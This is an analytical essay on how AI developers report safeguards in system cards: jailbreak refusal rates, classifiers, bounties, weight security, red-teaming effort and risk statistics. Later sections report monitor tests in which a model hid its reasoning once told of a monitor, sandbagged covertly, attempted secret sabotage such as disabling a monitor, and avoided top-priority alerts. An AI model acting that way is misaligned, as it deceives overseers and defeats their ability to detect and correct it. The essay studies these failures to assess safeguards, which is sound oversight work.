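Checks on past conversations can be slower and more thorough because no user is waiting. Anthropic uses more powerful classifiers for these checks than for real-time blocking. These classifiers help the company find jailbreaks that got through and count how often its real-time classifiers fail or block harmless requests. Privacy rules and limits on data retention restrict what they can examine. The safeguards also have to work on other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic reports "some technical implementation differences" in its offline monitoring there but doesn't explain them.

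Anthropic also looks for jailbreaks outside its own records. It hires firms to watch forums and black markets, and it pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a report of a universal jailbreak. It calculates that the top payment works out to $520 an hour if a skilled tester needs 50 hours. When it finds a jailbreak, Anthropic can have a language model write many variations on it, then train a classifier to block them. According to the redacted report, such repairs take one to ten days in many cases, and weeks or months for flaws that need a new defence.

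OpenAI lists offline detection as one of Astra's safeguard layers but mostly describes what happens after detection. An account that reaches a set risk threshold may receive a deeper automated review and sometimes a human review. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. Developers whose apps serve many people can attach an identifier for each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole app. The identifier is optional, and OpenAI does not disclose how much of its traffic includes one.

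The most important omission is how long it usually takes to ban a user after their first flagged request. OpenAI's case for tolerating an occasional failure assumes that it can stop an attacker in time, but its card doesn't give even a rough figure. Anthropic's overview has no section on bans.

Both companies also let vetted biologists and security specialists use their models with looser filters while continuing to monitor them.

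### Security of the weights

Anthropic's 2025 overview spends about eight pages on theft of model weights and five on misuse. It starts with who might steal the weights. The protections should stop most attempts by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, and state attacks that are not aimed specifically at Anthropic. They do not have to stop states that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

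Anthropic then describes six routes an attacker might take, including staff laptops, outside software, office break-ins and cloud servers. It explains several of the more than 100 controls it had added. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Company computers run only approved programs. Changes to sensitive code need extra review and a cryptographic signature.

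The least conventional measure is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights of a large model take up a great deal of space, so a low limit gives defenders time. If the weights have size W and the limit is B, copying them out takes at least:

t = W / B

As an illustration, transferring one terabyte at ten megabytes a second would take about 28 hours, but Anthropic publishes neither its limit nor the size of its models. It called the control preliminary and expected to reach a low enough limit "over time", so in May 2025 the control was still partly a plan.

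The overview also reports that 5.2 percent of Anthropic's staff worked in security and related roles, just inside the 5 to 10 percent that the company's standard anticipated. Anthropic admits to "exceptions and bypasses" in its controls, which it was working to reduce, but does not say how many there were or whether any affected the weights.

OpenAI's section on security controls in the Astra card is about 120 words long. The first paragraph lists types of protection, such as access controls, restrictions on outgoing data and a programme for insider threats. The second is mostly about containing models rather than preventing their theft, a pressing matter after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Elsewhere, OpenAI says that it encrypts saved copies of Astra and has tightened access to them. But it does not identify the attackers these measures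 should stop, so "access controls" could describe protection against a careless employee or a foreign intelligence service.

This comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, because its overview is a dedicated report, while the Astra card has to cover everything from medical advice to hacking. Anthropic's 2026 cards are as brief as the Astra card on weight security. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework instead set a security target for each threshold on a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute, and recommended level two for biology. Readers can infer from these targets roughly which attackers the company has in mind, but not what it has done to stop them.

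### Safeguards described by reference

Anthropic's cards can be brief because they rely on earlier documents. Companies commonly measure a new model's capabilities again but describe its safeguards as the same as an earlier model's. OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, for example, described its approach to mitigations as largely the same as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

OpenAI covers GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the Astra card and treats both as High in biology and cybersecurity. It describes their safeguards as the same as those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, so readers have to turn to an older card for the details. GPT-6 Sol must still have new activation classifiers built to the old design, because OpenAI trains these separately for each model. OpenAI names GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra as the first models to have such classifiers, but not GPT-5.6 Luna, and it is unclear from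 the Astra card whether GPT-6 Luna has any.

Some omissions are harmless, since repeating long descriptions of unchanged safeguards in every card would make real changes harder to spot. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 cybersecurity safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which are more capable models. If the safeguards are strong enough for those models, they should be strong enough for Sonnet 5, provided they work as well on it.

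The old description is adequate if the required strength of the safeguards, R(C) in the release rule, has not risen and their actual strength, S, has not fallen. S can fall even when the design stays the same, because refusals and activation classifiers depend on the particular model. OpenAI reran its jailbreak tests on the refusals of GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Less obviously, R(C) can rise as models get better at planning, because this makes an assumption behind Anthropic's 2025 design less safe. The design assumes that an attacker needs help for weeks. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that someone might instead get a good plan in a short session and carry it out alone, but thought this less likely.

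Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and reusing them looks reasonable here. Anthropic found only modest gains in biology over Mythos 5, and the biology experts who had tested both models rated Fable 5.1 equal or lower. But Anthropic had published an update on Fable 5's biology classifiers in August, and the Fable 5.1 card of 1 September doesn't specify which version it means. It refers to the safeguards "we deployed with Claude Fable 5", which could be the June version or the updated one.

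The old description fits weight security worst. In 2025, Anthropic's standard did not cover attacks by states that target the company, because testing should confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. A year later, Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security controls for Mythos 5 and linked to the 2025 announcement, even though an unprotected copy of the model could help well-resourced attackers. It also acknowledged that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think such states were making this a priority, and it was working on stronger protections. The controls may have improved a good deal since 2025, but the original reason for excluding those states no longer holds for Mythos 5.

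## How evidence that safeguards work is reported

Developers measure their safeguards in several ways. They count how often a model refuses, how much harmful content the classifiers catch, and how many harmless requests they block by mistake. They also try to break the safeguards themselves and bring in outsiders to try. The GPT-6 Astra card contains evidence of all these kinds, which makes it a good place to see how far each one goes. Some of the tests that OpenAI reports cover the model alone, and others cover the whole system:

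| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses jailbreak prompts, cybersecurity | 91.5% | 59.0% | Model alone |
| Refuses jailbreak prompts, severe biology | 98.2% | 10.3% | Model alone |
| Refuses harmful biology requests (SecureBio) | 82.9% | 66.2% | Whole system |
| Answers harmless biology requests (SecureBio) | 95.3% | 99% | Whole system |
| Automated search for new jailbreaks | Found some, number not given | – | Whole system |
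| Jailbreak testing by four outside firms | Found none that met the severity criteria | – | Whole system |

### Refusal rates

OpenAI tests the model on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, with the classifiers and other production safeguards turned off. Astra's result of 91.5 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of 88.4 to 94.4 percent, which suggests that the category contains a few hundred prompts.

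Astra did much better than Sol on these prompts, especially in biology. As OpenAI points out, though, attack programs wrote the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Any new model with different weaknesses would probably do better than Sol. OpenAI partly addresses this by taking half the prompts from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training, but the published rates combine the two halves. If all of Astra's cybersecurity failures came from that attacker's prompts, Astra failed on 17 percent of them, compared with the published combined rate of 8.5 percent.

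A fixed prompt also cannot adapt to a refusal. In a second test, attack programs converse with the model and change tactics based on its answers. The model passes a set of n attacks only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. OpenAI found that Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from the ones in its training. This result is the more convincing of the two, since few people who want a weapon will give up after one refusal.

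Results on requests without a jailbreak are more mixed. In biology, Astra scored 0.998 for safe responses to severe requests, up from Sol's 0.943. In cybersecurity, OpenAI scores each response from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe) and averages the scores. Astra got 0.970 on prompts from real chats, slightly below Sol's 0.983. In simulated computer tasks, it scored slightly lower than Sol on one set and slightly higher on a more realistic one. OpenAI reports no confidence intervals with these scores, so the small drops may be noise.

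### When refusals get weaker

Resistance to jailbreaks can fall from one model to the next. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-5.2 card that the Instant version did worse on a jailbreak test than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI attributed some of the failures to grading errors, but the rest seemed to be a real decline on requests for illicit help.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI again saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and then adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. He credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated. That seems right, because changing which requests a model should refuse does not necessarily make its refusals harder to get around.

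An outside test found a larger failure before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a benchmark that measures whether an agent can evade screening of synthetic DNA orders. With the biological classifiers off, earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued helping. SecureBio considered this less risky, though the help might still be applicable to a harmful sequence.

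SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and told OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the new model refused every request with the classifiers off. The outside testing worked as it should, but this result came from the same benchmark that had exposed the fault, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI fixed the general problem and not just this case.

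Throughout the assessment, the versions with production safeguards refused every request on this benchmark, because the classifiers blocked what the model would have answered. If SecureBio had tested only those versions, it would not have seen that the model's own refusals had nearly disappeared. SecureBio stresses that these refusals still matter, since a jailbreak might get past the classifiers and OpenAI might disable the classifiers for trusted users.

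### Recall and false positives

OpenAI tests its misuse monitor, the two-stage system of classifiers and safety reasoner, on difficult cases. For Astra, these were borderline conversations from real traffic, cases its investigators particularly wanted the system to catch, and invented examples of misuse that OpenAI had not seen in practice. Experts in biology and cybersecurity helped check them. OpenAI reports results for the two stages together, and describes the reasoning monitor's performance as comparable to GPT-5.5's.

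Astra needs stronger protection than GPT-5.5 did because OpenAI rates it as Critical. If its monitor is only "comparable" to the earlier one, most of the additional protection has to come from other safeguards, such as better refusals, the newer activation classifiers or limits on who gets access.

Recall on a test set of hard cases may also differ from recall in actual use. The 84 percent recall in the ChatGPT agent card, for example, is the share of OpenAI's chosen cases that the system caught. The system probably catches a larger share of the clumsy attempts that make up much of real misuse, and it may catch a smaller share of what skilled attackers send. Anthropic comes closer to measuring recall in actual use by using offline classifiers to count the failures of its real-time ones, but the count includes only failures that the offline classifiers detect.

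One of the main claims about safeguards in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is an estimate that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. This is hard to interpret without a figure for what the earlier safeguards blocked. If the old and new safeguards faced the same activity, the old ones must have blocked no more than about a tenth of it. If the new ones cover more kinds of activity, some of the increase comes from a broader definition of harm rather than better detection. OpenAI does acknowledge that the safeguards also affect harmless users, and lets them retry a prompt on a weaker model.

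SecureBio's test of Astra measured both sides of this trade-off. Its benchmark, BioTIER, contains harmful biology requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. A request counts as refused if the system blocks it or if a panel of models judges that the answer contains no real help. OpenAI reports that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the harmful requests and 4.7 percent of the harmless ones, while Sol refused 66.2 percent and 1 percent.

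The 82.9 percent is well below the biology scores from OpenAI's own tests, even though SecureBio had the safeguards on and OpenAI tested the model alone. A likely reason is that SecureBio decides for itself which requests a model should refuse, while OpenAI applies its own policy. The measured success rate of safeguards therefore depends a good deal on who decides what the model should refuse. SecureBio also noted when it tested Sol that the answers it counts as failures vary in how dangerous they are, so the remaining 17.1 percent is not a rate of catastrophic leaks.

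A false positive rate of 4.7 percent can also mean that nearly all blocks are mistakes. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The share of blocks that are correct is then:

correct blocks = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

If one biology request in a thousand were harmful and BioTIER's rates held for the rest of the traffic, the system would correctly block 829 out of a million such requests and wrongly block about 47,000. Fewer than 2 percent of the blocks would be correct. The real share of harmful requests may be higher or lower, but this helps explain why OpenAI does not ban everyone whose request it blocks. OpenAI describes action against accounts as a coarse tool in a field where many legitimate requests look suspicious.

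Developers can also measure how much of a model's ability users can still access with the safeguards on. OpenAI tested Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a software flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4 percent of the tasks under standard access and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, the programme for approved defenders. On tasks that imitate an attack to test a system's defences, it completed 7.4 percent under standard access and 76.9 percent under Daybreak Blue. Anthropic provides similar evidence in its finding that Fable 5 performs almost the same as the weaker Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

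These results are easy to interpret because they compare one model under two sets of restrictions. They also show that much of the work standard access prevents is legitimate. But the people who gave Astra these tasks were presumably not trying to disguise them, so the 2.4 percent figure doesn't indicate what an attacker with a good jailbreak could get.

### Effort spent on red-teaming

OpenAI tested the whole system by replaying jailbreaks it already knew, trying systematic variations on them, and running automated searches for new ones. One part of this work took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on the equivalent of Nvidia A100 chips, or a little over eight days on a thousand of them. The estimate covers running Astra but not the programs that attacked it, so the total computation was larger.

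Impressive as it is, this number measures how hard OpenAI looked. To learn how strong the safeguards are, a reader would also need to know how much it found. If H is the number of GPU-hours and J the number of new jailbreaks, the average cost of finding one is:

cost per jailbreak = H / J

OpenAI says that its searches found "additional jailbreaks" that got help with developing exploits, and that it put mitigations in place, but it does not say how many jailbreaks it found or how useful the help was. The number matters because OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. Hours of searching per jailbreak found (H/J) would be a rough measure of that effort. Two jailbreaks in 200,000 hours would mean 100,000 hours each, and 200 would mean 1,000 hours each.

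Even a published H/J would need adjustment. OpenAI's testers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary users cannot, so an outsider would probably need longer. But attackers need only one good jailbreak, and they may share it. Anthropic's top bounty payment implies that a universal jailbreak takes about 50 hours of skilled work, but that figure is an assumption behind the payment, not a test result.

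The results for old jailbreaks are clearer. OpenAI found no material regressions on the ones it replayed. Neither the known cybersecurity jailbreaks nor variations on them led to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. Astra gets a perfect score on that benchmark without safeguards, so this suggests that the safeguards work, at least against attacks OpenAI already knew about.

### Four firms that found nothing severe

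OpenAI also engaged four private red-teaming organizations, which it does not name. They tested Astra through a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, so they could look for weak points more methodically than ordinary users can. OpenAI judged the severity of a jailbreak by first assessing how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked, then whether it made the model less capable. The second step matters because a jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if it leaves the model unable to write an exploit. In cybersecurity, OpenAI used part of ExploitBench for screening and the full benchmark to measure the loss of ability.

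None of the four found a jailbreak that met the criteria. Their access makes this stronger evidence than the same result from users of the ordinary product, but OpenAI does not disclose how long they worked, how many people took part, where it set the cut-off for severity or whether they found lesser jailbreaks. Staufer and colleagues found much the same context missing from most evaluation reports.

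The amount of testing matters because "none found" can mean very different things. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still, with 95 percent confidence, be as high as:

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

If 30 attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 10 percent. If 3,000 failed, it could be as high as 0.1 percent. Without the number of attempts, readers cannot calculate this upper limit for the four firms' result.

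OpenAI does give such numbers for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in an email or web page hijack an agent. It tested dots, its always-on agents built on Astra, in 100 runs. In each run the agent received 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks. OpenAI saw no successful attacks, so with 95 percent confidence, the chance that any attack succeeds in a given run is below about 3 percent. The bound per email could be much lower, but emails in the same run are not independent.

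For another test of prompt injection, OpenAI names the outside firm, Gray Swan, and gives the number of attacks, 1,810. It also reports how the risk grows with repeated attempts. Within 15 attempts at a scenario, the estimated chance of a successful attack was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27 percent for Sol. OpenAI could presumably report the four firms' jailbreak testing the same way, although finding a new jailbreak is less uniform than running a fixed list of attacks.

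### Monitors for the model's own behaviour

A model that can hack well-defended systems could also cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI therefore treats Astra's own unauthorized actions as a second route to severe harm, and relies on its misalignment monitor as a backup to training. To test monitors of this kind, OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave and measured how often the monitors detected it.

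The results depend on what the monitor can read. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a honeypot, a target planted in the test environment. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. A monitor that could read only the reasoning also caught them all, until OpenAI told Astra about that monitor. Astra then wrote much less of its reasoning, and the monitor missed some attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything.

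Monitors did much worse at detecting sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none from either model. In a similar test on programming tasks, that layer caught 2.1 percent of Astra's sandbagging. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

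This is an unusually frank report of a safeguard failing. It also affects how much weight to put on capability findings, since the argument that a model is below a threshold assumes that it performed as well as it could in testing. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra rarely misbehaves without being told to. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol hard hacking tasks with a honeypot nearby and no instruction to attack it. Astra never attacked the honeypot, while Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4 percent of cases. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

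In the sabotage tests, OpenAI gave Astra real coding work along with a secret task, such as disabling a monitor or moving protected weights. A sensitive monitor with a full view caught nearly every successful attempt. But the production system also assigns each alert a priority, and Astra sometimes avoided the top one, which pages the security team. Recall alone would not have revealed this weakness, which matters because in a fast-moving attack, an alert that nobody reads until the next day may be little better than no alert.

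### When two layers fail together

An attacker who wants a dangerous answer from Astra has to get past both the model's refusals and the misuse monitor. The chance of doing so on one attempt is:

P(both fail) = P(model complies) × P(monitor misses, given that the model complied)

Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of the cybersecurity jailbreak prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor has an overall recall of 90 percent and so misses 10 percent of harmful answers. If the model and the monitor fail independently, both fail on 0.085 × 0.10 = 0.85 percent of these prompts. But a monitor with the same overall recall could miss every request that gets past the model, in which case both fail on 8.5 percent of the prompts and the monitor adds no protection.

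Small differences in this rate grow quickly with repetition. If q is the chance that both layers fail on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ:

| Monitor's recall on requests that get past the model | Both fail, per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (independent failures) | 0.85% | 8% | 57% |
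| 50% | 4.25% | 35% | 99% |
| 0% (failures coincide) | 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% |

The true risk probably lies between the first and last rows. OpenAI trains refusals and classifiers separately in biology, which should help, but a request that hides its purpose well enough to get past the model may also get past the monitor for the same reason. The table also shows that banning an attacker's account after ten attempts instead of a hundred cuts the risk from 57 to 8 percent if the layers are independent.

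OpenAI expects an attacker in biology to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so one forbidden answer would not be enough to make a weapon. If a project takes 20 such answers, an attacker would need about 2,350 attempts on average at a success rate of 0.85 percent, or 235 at 8.5 percent, and OpenAI should have time to notice at either rate. However, this assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption because once it has worked, it is likely to work on the next request as well. An attacker who finds one can get the other 19 answers with few further attempts.

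In the Astra card, OpenAI reports results for refusals and the misuse monitor separately, but not how often a jailbreak defeats both. SecureBio's 82.9 percent figure covers the whole system, but BioTIER tests which requests the system refuses, not how well it resists jailbreaks. OpenAI could measure how often jailbreaks defeat both safeguards by running its existing jailbreak prompts with the production safeguards on. It should also publish the separate rates, because the combined result did not show the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra.

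### Deciding whether the safeguards are enough

For Astra, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for public launch. Both the group and the leadership relied on the internal Safeguards Report. Publicly, OpenAI said, in the terms of its framework, that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

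That phrase sets a standard that outsiders cannot apply. OpenAI's framework asks staff to choose a level that each safeguard must reach, so the company should have pass marks internally. The safeguards section of the Astra card does not include any, so readers cannot tell whether 91.5 percent is comfortably above OpenAI's requirement for refusing cybersecurity jailbreaks, barely above it, or whether OpenAI has such a requirement at all. The card does include thresholds for its biology tests. For example, Astra scored 41.36 percent on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, below the indicative threshold of 54 percent, even with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI based that threshold on the performance of 19 scientists with doctorates.

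The results for OpenAI's other models suggest that refusal rates do not determine whether OpenAI finds its safeguards sufficient. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8 percent of the same cybersecurity prompts, and OpenAI also found its safeguards sufficient, though for High capability rather than Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3 percent of the severe biology prompts, and OpenAI had released it as a High model in biology with safeguards that it said would sufficiently minimize the risks. The comparison puts GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage because the prompts were designed to defeat models like it. Even so, the case for releasing it must have rested mainly on the other layers of safeguards, so the lack of a combined figure matters more.

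Readers of Anthropic's redacted 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards can follow the argument and dispute a particular step, such as the claim that an attacker needs dozens of answers. Constructive disagreement is much harder when a report gives only a one-line determination.

Anthropic's current policy, which introduced the public Risk Reports, also weighs the remaining risk against a model's benefits. This is more honest, because some risk always remains, but it makes a pass mark for the safeguards harder to define. A recall that is acceptable for a very useful model might be too low for a less useful one.

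Google DeepMind's requirement for a safety case is helpful because writing one forces staff to connect the test results to the conclusion. But its standard is an "acceptable" level of risk and, as with "sufficiently minimize", outsiders cannot tell what would meet it.

Each of the three companies makes the final judgement on the model it wants to release. Outside testers can influence that judgement, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra, but they only report findings and do not approve the release. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model.

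OpenAI does promise a limit on how hard its models' reasoning can become to monitor. In the Astra card, after reporting that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it did not specify the limit. Two and a half months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz notes is even better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. The new model may be within the limit, or OpenAI may have found the new evidence it wanted, but readers cannot tell from the promise alone whether OpenAI kept it.

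## How large the difference in detail is

Length is the easiest thing to measure. Take one model and one danger, count the pages on what the model can do, and divide by the pages on the safeguards against that danger:

D = length on capability / length on safeguards

If D is above 1, the system card devotes more space to capabilities than to safeguards. Both counts have to cover the same danger, because companies often test for five or six dangers and describe safeguards against only one or two.

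The table below compares the number of pages on descriptions and results of capability tests with the number on the threat model, the design and testing of safeguards, the security of the weights, and the argument that all of this is enough. The counts exclude tests for hateful content and the like, as well as alignment tests, which look for deception or sabotage by the model itself. Where a contents page gives only the start of each section, the count runs to the next heading, so it can be off by about a page.

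| Documents | Danger | Capability | Safeguards | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 card and safeguards report, 2025 | Biology and chemistry | 16 pages | 25 pages | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT agent card, 2025 | Biology and chemistry | About 15,000 characters | About 29,000 characters | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro safety report, 2025 | Weapons and hacking | About 5 pages | About 1.5 pages | 3.3 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, 2026 | Biology and chemistry | 16 pages | No separate section | – |
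| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, 2026 | Hacking | 6 pages | 7 to 8 pages | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra card, 2026 | – | No count | No count | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro card, 2026 | – | No count | No count | – |

The Opus 4 figures come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The ChatGPT agent figures are rough character counts because OpenAI publishes that card as a web page. They slightly understate how much the card says about capabilities, since OpenAI shows many of those results in charts.

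In two of the three document sets from 2025, safeguards took up more space than capabilities. The exception is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google had a fairly good reason to differ, since it had concluded that Gemini 3 Pro reached none of its Critical levels and so based its case for release on what the model could not do. Anthropic and OpenAI were relying on their safeguards, and wrote about them at length.

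That reason is weaker for hacking. Gemini 3 Pro had passed Google's alert threshold, which is set below the Critical level to warn that a model may be near it. Google DeepMind responded that it would keep its mitigations in place and that it assessed them to "substantially reduce the risk posed". The report contains no test result to support that assessment.

The Fable 5.1 card is the other awkward case. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, so its release does depend on biological safeguards. But the card's contents list has no heading for these safeguards, and the summary refers readers to those of Fable 5. For hacking, the card has separate sections on mitigations, what the safeguards cover and how well they resist attack.

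### What counts as a page about safeguards

The Opus 4 documents show how easily the measured difference in detail changes with the rule for counting pages. The Future of Life Institute counted 36 of the card's 122 pages as frontier risk evaluations. It separately listed 29 pages of alignment tests, 10.5 pages of general safety tests, and the safeguards report.

| What to include | Capability pages | Safeguard pages | D |
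|---|---|---|---|
| The card alone, without alignment or general safety tests | 36 | None listed | – |
| The card and the safeguards report | 36 | 25 | 1.4 |
| The same, for biology and chemistry only | 16 | 25 | 0.6 |
| The card, the safeguards report and the alignment tests | 36 | 54 | 0.7 |
| The card, the safeguards report and the general safety tests | 36 | 35.5 | 1.0 |

Someone who reads only the card will conclude that Anthropic said a lot about dangerous capabilities and almost nothing about safeguards. The third row is the fairest comparison. The 36 pages also cover hacking and autonomous AI research, which are outside the safeguards report's scope.

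These counts are approximate. The institute gives the alignment section as pages 22 to 51 in one place and 19 to 48 in another, and its page ranges for biology and for AI research overlap by three pages. Errors of that size do not change which side is longer in the third row. Adding Anthropic's overview of its ASL-3 protections would make the safeguards side longer still, though much of the overview summarizes the same measures.

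Alignment tests are harder to classify. OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour, so alignment tests count as tests of a safeguard against harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. If a person seeks help with a weapon, what matters is whether the model refuses and whether the classifiers work, and a test of whether the model lies about finishing a task is weak evidence of either.

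D for the Fable 5.1 card depends heavily on which pages are counted. The card has 22 pages on biology and hacking capabilities and 7 to 8 on safeguards in those areas, which makes D about 3. If the roughly 49-page alignment assessment counts as safeguards, and the nine or so pages on automated AI research count as capability, D falls to between 0.5 and 0.6. But eight of the 49 pages cover how well the model can evade monitoring, which is a dangerous capability. Counting those eight as capability instead raises D to about 0.8.

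Companion documents also complicate the figures for 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, spends about ten pages arguing that catastrophic harm from a misaligned model would probably be stopped. An appendix has about three pages on how well offline monitoring works inside the company and less than a page on the security of the weights. None of these pages concern a stranger asking for help with a pathogen, so they do not supply what is missing from the biology row. Anthropic's policy also requires these reports to cover safeguards against misuse, but the table does not include any pages on those safeguards. Counting them could lower D for biology substantially.

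### Long sections with few results

Even a careful page count doesn't distinguish reassurance from test results. In the ChatGPT agent card, nearly all of the 15,000 characters on capability describe tests and their results, but only about 10,000 of the 29,000 characters on safeguards report tests. About 8,000 more set out the threat model and the categories of dangerous information. The rest covers design, security and OpenAI's argument that the remaining risks are acceptable.

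If only the text about tests is counted, capabilities get about 1.4 times as much as safeguards. The other 19,000 characters are still useful, since a reader needs the threat model to judge the results. But someone who wants to know how well the safeguards work will find less about that than the overall length suggests.

Google's report has a clearer example of a long but uninformative passage. Its sample of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about whether penguins are better at swimming than flying takes up about a page, while the "Mitigation Assessment" section is about 90 words long.

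The Future of Life Institute's ratings support the same conclusion. Besides counting pages, the institute rated how much detail each company gave about its capability tests. Google's description of its hacking tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on pages 11 to 13 of the model card, was rated "high". OpenAI's description of its tests for o3, on pages 15 to 22, was rated "moderate". The institute noted that Google had also published its test suite, which lets outsiders inspect the tasks but isn't reflected in a page count.

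### Eight matched items

A better test is whether a company reports the same kinds of facts on both sides. Eight of them have a natural counterpart:

- **Scope:** the danger, and the version or layer of protection under test
- **Test set and size:** what the cases are and how many there are
- **Conditions:** tools, attempts, and which safeguards were on
- **Effort:** how many people, hours, attempts or computers went into the test
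- **Result:** what happened, preferably as a number
- **Error:** a margin of error for a capability score, or a rate of false alarms for a safeguard
- **Pass mark:** the result that would have changed the decision
- **Outside testing:** who else tested it and what they found

An item earns a full point if the company reports it for most of its tests on that side (capabilities or safeguards), and half a point if the company reports it for only some of them or leaves out an important part. A general assurance earns no points. The table shows the scores for biology and chemistry for ChatGPT agent, weapons and hacking for Gemini 3 Pro, and misuse in biology and hacking for Astra. Each pair lists the capability score first and the safeguard score second.

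| Item | ChatGPT agent | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1 / 1 | 1 / ½ | 1 / 1 |
| Test set and size | 1 / ½ | ½ / 0 | 1 / ½ |
| Conditions | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Effort | ½ / 1 | ½ / 0 | 1 / ½ |
| Result | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Error | 1 / ½ | ½ / 0 | ½ / 1 |
| Pass mark | ½ / ½ | ½ / 0 | ½ / 0 |
| Outside testing | 1 / 1 | ½ / ½ | 1 / 1 |
| **Total out of 8** | **7 / 6½** | **5½ / 1** | **7 / 6** |

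The totals depend on judgement, and another scorer could easily move one by a point. But the gap is small for OpenAI and large for Google whether half points count as half, zero or full points. If they count as zero, the pairs are 6 and 5 for ChatGPT agent, 3 and 0 for Gemini, and 6 and 5 for Astra. If they count as full points, the pairs are 8 and 8 for ChatGPT agent, 8 and 2 for Gemini, and 8 and 7 for Astra.

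OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent gives specifics about both dangerous capabilities and safeguards. On capabilities, it reports that the virology test had 350 questions and the laboratory-protocol test had 108. It also reports that two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours with the model and seven other specialists spent three to five hours each.

The safeguard tests are described at a similar level of detail. Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 179 sets of conversations, and OpenAI found that 16 of the sets exceeded its internal risk thresholds. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, spent 40 hours testing over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, which OpenAI patched.

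Most of the missing half points are for the automated tests. OpenAI described the prompts it used to test refusals and the reasoning monitor, but did not say how many there were. It reported the monitor's precision: about 65 percent of its flags on hard cases were correct. A reader cannot calculate a false positive rate from this without knowing how many harmless cases the set contained.

OpenAI set one target for a safeguard, requiring the classifier that picks out conversations about biology to catch at least 95 percent of them. The safeguard side gets half a point because this target covers only the first stage. The capability side also gets half a point, because OpenAI compared the model with human experts but did not say what score on any test would have led it to rate the model High.

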